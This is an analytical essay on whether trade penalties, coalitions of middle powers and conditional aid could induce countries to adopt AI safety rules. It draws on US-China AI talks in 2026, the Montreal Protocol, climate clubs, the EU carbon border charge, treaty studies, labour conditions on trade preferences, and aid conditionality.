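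On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place, but at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

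The same meetings dealt with trade. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two countries were still working on a pledge to lower tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, and extended their trade truce by two months. A cut of 10 percentage points would save importers about $3 billion a year. Neither government appears to have made the cuts depend on AI safety, and they would probably be too small to encourage much restraint. Chip exports would be a bigger incentive, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they remain in dispute.

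Sceptics expected little from the Washington summit. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collected predictions beforehand from fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis. Kevin Allison predicted at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, partly because China's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. The summit produced roughly that. James Lewis said that none of China's past commitments had amounted to much. Elly Rostoum said that the United States and China had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, but that any force the deal once had was mostly gone.

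Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Bessent's comments support her view. He praised the military understanding but said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

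On a hopeful reading, the two governments fear many of the same things. GCSP's essay lists cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over highly autonomous systems. It finds growing support in both countries for testing powerful models before release and reporting serious incidents, and suggests a common reporting deadline of about 72 hours. Emily Otto, another fellow Lewis and colleagues consulted, thinks either country would rush to stop an AI system that was improving itself out of control. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency.

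So far the sceptics have the stronger argument about restraint. A hotline is useful after something has gone wrong, and human control of military operations doesn't limit which models anyone may train. But the November agenda included testing models before deployment, which is close to what a safety agreement would need. Further talks will achieve more if each country is merely afraid to pause alone than if each is determined to race.

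### What middle powers could do

Other countries might still change the leading countries' incentives. CCIA's argument about global markets implies that middle powers, countries with some weight in AI but no leading role, have leverage. If developers need foreign customers to recover their costs, those customers can set terms. CCIA concedes that bigger companies may accept unwelcome rules on where they keep data and computers because the EU market is too large to bypass.

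Suppose a safety test costs an American developer $5 million. A country where the developer earns $3 million can't insist on the test, because the developer would leave. If fifteen such countries acted together, the developer would stand to lose $45 million, so it would pay for the test. It would then have less reason to fight the same requirement at home, and might even support one that made its domestic competitors pay too. That could change the politics in Washington without any foreign government having to win a trade dispute there.

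A coalition could also make winning the race less valuable by refusing to buy from whichever country had abandoned safety limits. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. But the coalition's members would have to be willing to follow through, and they would find it very hard to refuse a system that could cure diseases or strengthen their armies.

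No such coalition appears to exist yet, but existing laws and company practices offer a starting point. GCSP's essay notes that South Korea and Brazil have passed AI laws, and that the Emirati company G42 scrutinizes its models more closely as they become more capable. The EU already places duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These countries would still have to agree on a common requirement and resist American pressure to drop it. Several likely members depend on American chips, and Washington could offer one of them lower tariffs to leave the coalition.

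A coalition would also have less influence over some developers than others. Chinese companies that give their models away have little revenue to lose, and a sales rule wouldn't apply to a model that a laboratory kept for internal use or supplied only to its country's army. Middle powers could probably get better testing of commercial American models long before they could stop a race between the American and Chinese governments. If those two governments reached an agreement, rewards for smaller countries would become more useful, because developers would have a reason to look for countries with looser rules.

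### Values and evidence

Some of these disagreements are about values. Wagner could accept that a foreign standard would make the Congo safer and still object to having had no part in writing it. People also differ over how much growth a poor country should give up to reduce a danger to everyone, and how much protectionism to tolerate for the sake of safety.

Researchers could settle more of the factual questions. They could test for protectionism by comparing how regulators treat foreign and domestic systems with similar safety records. They could test Gomes's argument by studying whether foreign users switched to other monitored services or to models they could run without monitoring during the nearly three weeks in June 2026 when Anthropic's two most advanced models were unavailable. They could also test middle-power leverage in Europe by tracking whether American developers meet the AI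 Act's requirements or keep their best models out of the EU. The incident channel will be more credible if either government uses it to report an embarrassing failure at one of its own laboratories.

The size of the danger is also a question of fact, but evidence may not settle it in time. Trump has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", according to Dunya News, while ABC News reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. Someone who accepts that estimate would give up a great deal of trade to reduce the risk, while someone who agrees with Trump would see no reason to give up any.

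## Does the threat of lost trade bring countries in and change their conduct?

Governments have tied trade to agreements on ozone, climate, labour and human rights for decades, which gives some idea of what a similar scheme could do for AI. These arrangements have had different results in getting countries to join than in changing their conduct.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets three tests for a treaty. It must attract broad participation, make its members comply, and do both while requiring a large change in behaviour. Passing one or two of these is easy. Almost every country has joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and all of them comply, but it doesn't require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts from rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it and promised to bring emissions 6%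 below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above that level. Russia joined with an allowance far bigger than its emissions, so it didn't have to cut them.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 1990 its members had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting them to those countries. They also banned imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. The OECD described this use of trade restrictions as novel.

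Barrett thinks the treaty holds lessons for climate negotiators, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In his account, the trade ban meant that a country that stayed out lost both its suppliers and its customers. Members wanted to enforce the ban because it kept CFC production from moving to countries without limits. This made the threat believable, which is unusual for a trade penalty.

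The ban also became stronger as membership grew. Suppose joining costs a country 6 units, and losing access to each 1% of the world market costs it 0.1 units. The country does better by joining once members make up more than 60% of the market, and each new member then makes staying out more expensive for the rest. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so the ban applied to a large share of the market from the start.

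Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, but the trade ban was not the only reason. Rich members also paid poorer ones to comply, chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the United States expected to gain from phasing out CFCs even if it acted alone. Taiwan is perhaps the best evidence of the ban's own effect. It could not join the treaty or receive its money, but it followed the phase-out schedule anyway, partly to protect its exports.

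The treaty let members trade with a country that hadn't joined if they found that it fully met the limits. This is similar to the certificate that Trager and colleagues propose for AI. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Customs officers would have struggled to tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs, just as they would struggle to tell whether a chatbot had designed a metal casing.

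### A climate club with a tariff on outsiders

Carbon dioxide is harder to limit than CFCs because almost every industry emits it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked whether a trade penalty could still bring most countries into an agreement. Each member of his club would keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target. Members would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content.

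Without a club, a country that cares only about its own welfare prices carbon at

τ = θγ,

where γ is the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide and θ is the country's share of the world economy. If a tonne does $25 of damage, a country with a tenth of the world economy sets a price of $2.50. Averaged over real countries, this gives a carbon price about 12% as high as the efficient one.

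Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. A club counted as stable if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together. His example is the United States deciding whether to join when the other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| American choice | Cost of cutting emissions | Reduced climate damage | Effect of tariffs | Total |
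|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

With no tariff, joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion worse off, which is C − B in the joining condition. The tariff adds a reward R of $52.3 billion, made up of the $15.6 billion the country avoids losing and the $36.7 billion it gains from its own tariffs on outsiders. Joining therefore leaves it $44.1 billion better off.

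Most of that reward depends on having outsiders left to tax, so the last country to join gets none of it and only escapes the penalty. Nordhaus puts that penalty at $10 billion a year for the United States if every other country has joined and the tariff is 2%. This is still slightly more than $8.2 billion.

The number of regions that join depends heavily on how much the club requires of them. Nordhaus gives most of his results in a chart, but he describes these cases in the text.

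| Target carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

With a target carbon price of $50 and a 6% tariff, the world gains $228 billion a year and loses only $0.7 billion through distorted trade. With a $100 target, hardly any countries join, and at mid-range tariffs the global average carbon price is lower than under the $50 target.

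Participation falls because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price. In the model, doubling the carbon price doubles the emissions cut, and each further tonne costs more than the last, so the total cost roughly quadruples. Raising the price from $25 to $100 multiplies the cost by about 16. The American net cost of $8.2 billion would become roughly $131 billion, while a 4% tariff would hurt no more than before. The penalty also weakens as members leave, because fewer countries impose it.

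### What the club model assumes

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments have rewritten trade law to allow the tariff. He also assumes that a small tariff benefits the country imposing it by pushing down foreign exporters' prices, which makes members willing to impose it. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose lacks this advantage, because a country that refuses goods collects no duty on them. A moderate tariff on uncertified countries might be easier to sustain than a ban, although it would let their AI products in.

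*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models trade in 18 industries, lets countries outside a climate club retaliate with their own trade taxes, and finds the highest carbon price that every country would accept. If the European Union and the United States start the club, that price is $53 a tonne and world emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is also a founder, the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28%, about two-thirds of the cut that ideal carbon pricing would achieve. So the size of the founders' combined market matters a great deal, and the three largest economies could set a fairly demanding standard if they agreed on it.

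A higher standard may also need a much harsher penalty. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best climate club would set a carbon tax of $100 a tonne, put a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods and include every country except Russia. Governments seem unlikely to keep a tariff that high on a major trading partner for long.

No group of countries has tried any of this. The G7's Climate Club has no penalty tariff, and *In the Vortex of Great Power Competition* (Mehling, 2025) reports that transatlantic talks on limiting emissions from steel and aluminium failed, partly because of pressure from domestic interests. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a new club whose members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050 and put high, rising tariffs on outsiders' carbon-intensive goods. The case for climate clubs still rests on models in which governments consistently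 follow their national economic interest, but Mehling describes American climate policy reversing with almost every change of president.

The models leave out the possibility of a threshold beyond which damage is unlimited. Nordhaus notes that if emissions had such a threshold, many different combinations of countries could keep the world below it, and the agreement might survive one departure but not several. Damage from AI might also have such a threshold. A country deciding whether to join would then care less about tariffs than about whether avoiding disaster could depend on its own restraint.

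### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU has chosen a narrower measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. CBAM's main purpose is to equalise carbon costs between European and foreign producers. According to *How to navigate the EU’s CBAM trilemma*, EU institutions have also repeatedly called it a way to prompt other countries to adopt climate policies as strict as Europe's.

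The incentive comes from a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose the European price is €80 a tonne and a Turkish steelmaker pays nothing at home. The EU collects €80 for every tonne of carbon emitted in making the steel it imports. If Turkey introduces its own €80 price, the steelmaker pays the same on its exports to Europe, but the Turkish treasury gets the money.

Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and its officials cited the border charge as one reason. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, but it had planned to widen the market long before, and it began by giving the new industries free permits to cover all their emissions. The timing is consistent with CBAM working, but nobody yet has the data to separate its influence from everything else that affects these decisions, and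 the charge has applied for less than a year.

The effect may be small. Suppose a foreign steel industry emits 100 tonnes and sells a tenth of its output to Europe. At €80 a tonne, CBAM costs it €800. A domestic price on all its emissions would cost €8,000, so a government that just wanted to keep the €800 would do better to tax only those exports. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that even ideal carbon border taxes would achieve only 3.4% of the emissions cut that globally optimal carbon pricing would. The taxes miss goods that aren't traded, they use industry averages that no single factory can change, and they lower world energy prices, which encourages people elsewhere to burn more fuel. The estimate doesn't include emissions cuts by governments that adopt a carbon price in response to the taxes.

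An import rule limited to AI products would likewise put only a small share of most countries' trade at risk. Nordhaus avoided this weakness by choosing a tariff on all goods.

### Evidence from 224 treaty studies

Models can't show whether penalties change conduct in practice. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review and meta-analysis of treaties' effects, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies measuring a treaty's effect. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

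The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides the estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. This shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, but not how large it is. A tiny effect measured precisely can score higher than a large one measured imprecisely.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that seemed to help this second group. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no apparent difference. The Convention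 on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences afterwards.

The success of trade treaties is limited evidence that the threat of lost trade would make countries follow AI safety rules. A country that joins a trade treaty wants more trade, and its exporters will complain if another member breaks the rules, but the same country might not regulate its AI companies to keep that trade. According to the Nautilus interview, enforcement made no difference to how well trade and finance treaties worked, which suggests that they work because members want what the treaties require.

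The enforcement finding is more relevant. The team had already planned to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the finding didn't come from searching through the data. But governments choose which treaties have enforcement clauses, and they may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to obey. In that case, the clause would accompany good conduct without causing it. The studies also found larger effects when they measured from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. That could mean that negotiating changes governments' behaviour, or that governments sign when they are already changing it. Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence.

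### Ozone clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements that mention ozone provide a more direct test. In the World Bank working paper *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) found 44 regional trade agreements that required members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. They examined whether these clauses affected both what countries ratified and what they used.

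Countries in trade agreements with an ozone clause ratified the Montreal Protocol's later amendments sooner. Countries in trade agreements without an ozone clause also ratified sooner, but the effect of the clauses was stronger. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments ratified quickly to protect their gains from trade.

Ordinary trade agreements slightly increased countries' use of several ozone-depleting substances, though countries usually stayed within their legal limits. When an agreement included an ozone clause, the increase was smaller or disappeared, and use of some substances fell. This is good evidence that a trade-linked clause can change behaviour. But most countries were already using less than the protocol allowed, so the clauses mainly stopped them from using up their spare allowance.

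Oddly, it made no difference whether a country could enforce the clause through the trade agreement's own dispute process. Lundberg and colleagues think a link to a binding treaty was enough. No such treaty exists for AI, so a clause in a trade agreement would have to do more by itself to change countries' conduct.

They also found that as limits on one group of refrigerants tightened, countries used more hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a substitute. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but the most common one warms the planet about 1,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The protocol didn't cover HFCs until 2016. Trade agreements strengthened this shift, and ozone clauses did nothing to stop it. AI developers could respond similarly to a limit on training by putting more computing power into running a model after training it.

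Even this treaty has had a serious breach. Lundberg and colleagues cite evidence that China increased its production and use of CFC-11, which the protocol had banned.

### Human rights conditions on tariff preferences

Governments have also attached conditions to trade that threaten a ruler's hold on power, and here the results are much worse.

In 2005 the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton published a study of 177 states from 1972 to 2002. Trade agreements with "hard" human rights standards, which let members withdraw benefits from a violator, were associated with less repression. "Soft" standards, which had no such link to benefits, and ordinary human rights treaties made no systematic difference. In 2013 Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt accounted for the possibility that governments choose agreements they already intend to honour, and the benefit of hard standards largely disappeared.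 The statistical evidence that trade penalties reduce repression is therefore fairly weak.

The EU has also been quite good at getting countries to ratify conventions in return for trade preferences, but has found it harder to get them to comply. Under its GSP+ scheme, vulnerable developing countries pay no duty on about two-thirds of product categories if they ratify and implement 27 conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. El Salvador ratified the two main conventions on trade unions in 2006 to qualify. Pakistan gained the preferences in January 2014, resumed executions that December and put more than 300 people to death the following year. The EU objected but left the preferences in place.

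The EU suspended Sri Lanka's trade preferences in 2010 because of human rights abuses. The government at the time gave up the preferences rather than accept the EU's terms, though the lost trade may have added to its unpopularity. Sri Lanka regained the preferences in 2017, after voters had chosen a new president who wanted better relations with Europe.

Cambodia provides the clearest test. As one of the world's poorest countries, it could sell everything except weapons to the EU duty-free, under a scheme the EU can suspend for serious and systematic abuses. In 2017 police arrested the main opposition leader, Kem Sokha, and the courts dissolved his party. The EU began a formal review. The threat of suspension brought a small concession in November 2019, just before a deadline in the review, when a court released Kem Sokha from house arrest but kept the treason charge against him.

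Cambodia did not do enough to satisfy the EU, which restored duties on about a fifth of the country's exports in August 2020. These included some clothing and shoes, and all travel goods and sugar, worth about €1 billion a year. At 12%, a typical European duty on clothing, the duties would total about €120 million a year. Meanwhile, Cambodia's sales to the United States grew.

Political conditions then worsened. In March 2023 a court sentenced Kem Sokha to 27 years of house arrest. The authorities kept the main remaining opposition party out of that July's election, and the ruling party won 120 of the 125 seats. Hun Sen, prime minister since 1985, handed the post to his son. The penalty fell mostly on factories and their workers, and meeting the demand would have required the ruling family to risk losing power, so no plausible tariff would have made compliance worthwhile for them.

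### Factory inspections in Cambodia and Mexico

Cambodia had responded much better to an earlier offer. The United States was then limiting clothing imports with quotas, and in 1999 it promised Cambodia a bigger quota each year if working conditions in its garment factories improved. This bonus could initially reach 14%. Inspectors from the International Labour Organization (ILO) visited the factories, and the US government used their findings when it set the bonus.

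The bonus went to the whole country, so a factory could have benefited from other factories' improvements without making any of its own. The Cambodian government prevented this by allowing only factories that accepted inspection to export under the quota. The ILO also publicly named factories that failed to fix their problems, which mattered to foreign clothing brands.

Pay, working hours and safety improved. The gains outlasted the reward, which ended when the worldwide quota system expired at the start of 2005. Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown and colleagues later found in inspection records that progress slowed after the ILO stopped naming offenders in 2006, but factories didn't return to their original conditions. By then buyers had their own reasons to care about conditions. The agreement did far less for workers' freedom to organise. In January 2004, while the bonus was still in effect, gunmen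 murdered Chea Vichea, the leader of Cambodia's best-known independent union.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, goes further by penalising individual workplaces. If workers at a Mexican plant can't freely choose a union, the United States can ask Mexico to investigate, and it can delay settling customs duties on the plant's goods in the meantime. If the problem continues, the plant can lose its tariff preference, and repeat offenders can lose the right to ship to the United States at all.

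The first cases came in 2021. In one, Mexican officials had stopped a vote on the existing union contract at a General Motors plant in Silao because of irregularities. After the United States stepped in, workers voted the contract down in August 2021 and elected an independent union the following February. The United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times by early 2025, often after complaints from workers or unions. But in 2024 an international panel dismissed the American complaint about a mine because the dispute began before the agreement took effect. Mexico also has only a very restricted right to use the mechanism against American plants, which weakens its legitimacy.

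These cases show that the mechanism can change a particular workplace quickly, but not how much conditions improved across Mexico, since officials choose which plants to pursue. Mexico had also rewritten its labour law in 2019, partly to get the trade agreement through the US Congress, so inspectors were often enforcing rules that the government already supported.

### Which of these features AI shares

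In the successful cases, governments could meet the demands without giving up power or a major industry. Most countries could accept an AI licensing law on the same terms, since they have few frontier developers to restrain. A scheme that required only such a law might attract members as quickly as Nordhaus's climate club does at a carbon price of $25. Asking the United States or China to stop training their most powerful models is more like asking them to join the club at $100, or asking Hun Sen to allow a fair election.

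Members also need a reason to carry out the threat. The ozone treaty's trade ban protected members' companies from competitors that faced no limits, and shutting out a small country's unlicensed AI developers could protect licensed ones in the same way. But the threat would be least believable against the United States, whose models and chips the members would miss most.

CFCs were also easier to replace than the most capable AI systems are. Refrigerator makers could switch to something that cooled food just as well. Some uses of AI may have an equally good and safer alternative, such as a narrow medical tool in place of a general-purpose agent. But a laboratory trying to build the most capable system in the world has no such alternative, because its goal is the capability itself.

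The Cambodian and Mexican inspections suggest a change to the certification plan. Trager and colleagues would penalise whole countries, including their careful exporters, which could turn each decision into a diplomatic crisis. Importing governments could instead start with a single data centre or company and refuse its services until the regulator in its home country had dealt with the problem. Employees at AI laboratories could report violations, as Mexican workers do. A small penalty would be more believable than a large one, as with tiers of access to hosted models.

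The threat of lost trade would work best on companies that sell abroad from a known site, such as a garment factory, which can't relocate quickly and where inspectors can count the fire exits. It would work less well on AI developers, because they can train their next model on rented computers in another country.

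## Does conditional money change what governments do?

Donors have attached conditions to aid for more than forty years. Recipients have often broken the conditions and kept the money, partly because donors have strong reasons to pay anyway.

### Why donors pay when countries break the terms

*When is foreign aid policy credible* (Svensson, 1997) models a donor that cares about a country's poor and a government that decides how hard to work at reform. The donor gives more where need is greater. The government knows that reducing poverty would bring it less aid, so it has little reason to try. A condition could partly solve this problem, but only if the donor could bind itself to pay more after a success than after a failure.

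Suppose a donor promises 10 units if a government reforms and nothing if it doesn't, and reform costs the government 3. If the government believes the donor, it gains 7 by reforming. But if it expects the donor to relent and send 8 anyway once poor people begin to suffer, reform brings only 2 extra units at a cost of 3, so the government doesn't reform. A bigger promise would help only if it widened the gap between what the donor pays with reform and without it.

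Aid agencies are also under pressure to spend their budgets. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, points out that taxpayers can't see what aid achieves abroad but can see how much their government gives, so agencies come to treat spending as an achievement. In many departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, as much as 40% of annual spending took place in the last two months of the budget year. Only 2% of the Sida staff who answered a survey said promotions depended on how well their past projects had performed. An agency usually commits money to a country before it knows whether the country will reform. By the time it finds out, it has no other use for the money, and leaving it unspent may reduce next year's budget.

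Suppliers add to the pressure to keep paying. Consultants and companies in the donor country lose income when payments stop and, unlike poor people abroad, they can lobby the ministers who decide. An AI fund that bought computing time from American or European cloud companies would create this kind of lobby.

Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, proposed committing aid to a group of countries and dividing it afterwards according to their relative performance. Suppose an agency commits 100 units to ten countries and only five keep their promises. It can give those five 20 each, so it can withhold money from the others and still spend its budget. Comparing countries also helps the agency judge whether a government was unlucky or didn't try to keep its promises, since a fall in world prices may hurt all ten. The method could work for AI licensing laws, although governments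 competing for the same money might not share good safety methods.

Candel-Sánchez (2014) proposes a different remedy in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, in which donors would gain or lose money depending on the recipient's policy, though few donors would volunteer for that. *Samaritans, Rotten Kids and Policy Conditionality* argues that conditions can survive in theory even when donors have little ability to commit to them.

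### Four decades of loans for reform

In 1980 the World Bank began structural adjustment lending, in which it paid out loans over several years in return for reforms such as lower trade barriers. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, started with 272 loans completed by 1995 and had enough data to analyse 182. The Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of its management, had judged 117 of these successes and 65 failures. It based this on whether the government really reformed, which is a better test than whether it met every formal condition. The Bank paid out almost all adjustment loans in full, even when governments hadn't met the conditions.

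Domestic politics predicted the results fairly well. Elected governments ran half of the successful programmes but only a third of the failed ones, and political crises were almost three times as common during the failures. The Bank spent more time supervising the failures, an average of 101 staff weeks compared with 69 for the successes, because it tried to rescue them. Once Dollar and Svensson allowed for this, nothing the Bank did had a detectable effect on success. They concluded that donors should look for governments that are committed to reform instead of trying to create that commitment.

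Every country in Dollar and Svensson's sample had a loan, so their data couldn't show whether having one helped. They think a loan may still help a sincere government bind itself to its policies. A minister who already wanted to license AI developers could likewise use a foreign grant to make the licensing law harder for a successor to repeal.

Easterly (2004), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, studied the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) between 1980 and 1999. They averaged 19 loans each, and Argentina had 30. Their income per person grew by 0.1% a year, compared with 0.3% for all developing countries. Countries in trouble borrow more, so slow growth alone doesn't prove that the loans failed. Easterly tried to correct for this and still found no positive effect on policy or growth. Countries that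 had already received many loans were no less likely to get another.

The IMF has been more willing to stop paying. *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) found that compliance problems interrupted 371 of the 668 programmes the IMF approved between 1980 and 2009, and 241 of those never resumed. A programme stops when a country misses a binding condition, unless the IMF's board grants a waiver. Programmes that began with more conditions were more likely to fail. The IMF department that knows the country drafts the programme, and other departments then add conditions on the subjects they care about. A government in a crisis signs anyway and expects waivers later. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian said nobody expected the country to meet them all.

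An AI fund run by several agencies could easily have the same problem if each agency added its own terms on privacy, jobs or copyright. A country that failed to meet a short list of terms would have less of an excuse.

Stopping a programme can also cost a country more than the missing instalment. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) studied 763 IMF programmes and found that interruptions undermined investors' confidence and raised governments' borrowing costs. But countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with easier conditions, according to a review of 21 recent studies in *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* (Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques). A fund for AI safety would probably face similar pressure to excuse its donors' allies.

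Some of the evidence is more favourable. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, argues that aid has influenced policy for the better. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* finds that conditions had generally not made aid more effective, but names Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana as exceptions, partly because they compensated people who lost from reform. Uganda and Ghana were also the only two of Easterly's twelve African countries with substantial growth, though both had serious inflation. Compensation might work for AI too, if a fund helped local companies pay for the tests a new law required.

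### Paying for the cost of a change

Other schemes have changed what donors pay for.

| Scheme | Money | Condition | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund (since 1991) | $4.5 billion in grants | Phasing out listed chemicals | National reports and independent checks |
| HFC-23 credits (mainly 2005–2012) | Several billion euros | Destroying a waste gas | Factory records, checked by auditors the factories hired |
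| Norway's forest agreements (since 2008) | Up to $1 billion each for Brazil and Indonesia, $250 million for Guyana | Less deforestation than an agreed level | Mainly satellite images |
| Millennium Challenge Corporation (since 2004) | About $17 billion | Good scores on governance and policy | Indicators from outside organisations |
| Global Fund health grants (since 2002) | More than $65 billion | Progress towards health targets | Recipients' reports, checked by local agents |

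The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. It has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its publication *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without a controlled chemical. If a refrigerator factory needs $500,000 of new equipment to switch, and would have spent $100,000 on routine replacement anyway, it can claim $400,000. The owner neither profits from the grant nor loses money by converting, so R is roughly equal to C in the joining condition.

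The fund also signs agreements covering a whole country's use of a chemical. It pays in instalments, after independent checks that the country stayed under its limit, and can deduct a fixed sum for each kilogram above it. It won't pay to convert factories built after a cut-off date, which for CFCs was 25 July 1995, so nobody could build a new plant afterwards to collect the conversion money.

Many factories had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs, greenhouse gases that the treaty now also limits. A 2025 paper from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, lists these factories as eligible for funding for a second conversion, whether or not they paid for the first one themselves. Refusing them would have penalised companies that acted early.

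The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The protocol's trade ban also pushed countries to comply, so the fund was not the only cause. Cutting HFCs is a newer test. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost every country has met its initial target. But for most developing countries, that target was only to stop increasing their use.

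### The gas that factories were paid to destroy

Another scheme in the same industry went badly wrong. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. By the scheme's figure, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning the gas is cheap, but most factories in developing countries released it because no law prohibited this.

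Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and European companies bought the credits to cover their own emissions. Nineteen projects that cut emissions of the gas HFC-23, mostly in China and India, produced about half of all the credits issued by 2010.

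A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 300 tonnes (3% as much) of HFC-23 as waste would earn 3.51 million credits by burning the HFC-23. At €10 each, the credits would be worth about €35 million. Improving the process to halve the waste would lose the factory about €17.5 million a year, while each extra tonne of refrigerant would bring in €3,510 of credits on top of its sale price. Michael Wara, then at Stanford University, calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits were worth €4.7 billion and that paying directly for the destruction would cost less than €100 million.

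A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the payment, and a reduction is additional if the payment caused it. Burning the gas was additional at first, because the factories had been releasing it. But the baseline was the amount of gas each factory produced, which the factory controlled. If a factory could have produced 150 tonnes but produced 300 to earn more credits, only half of the reduction it was credited with was real.

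The extra gas did little harm if the factory burned it. The harm came from selling the credits, because each one let a buyer release a tonne of carbon dioxide. In this example, buyers could have released about 1.75 million extra tonnes a year in exchange for the destruction of gas that the factory never needed to make.

The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this. They admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, limited credits to each factory's highest output in those years, and capped the waste rate at 3%. But a factory could still profit by producing right up to the limits. Lambert Schneider analysed the factories' monitoring reports and found two that produced less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it, then more when they could. In 2015 he and Anja Kollmuss reported clearer evidence from a related scheme in Russia. Factories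 there raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by producing more of it.

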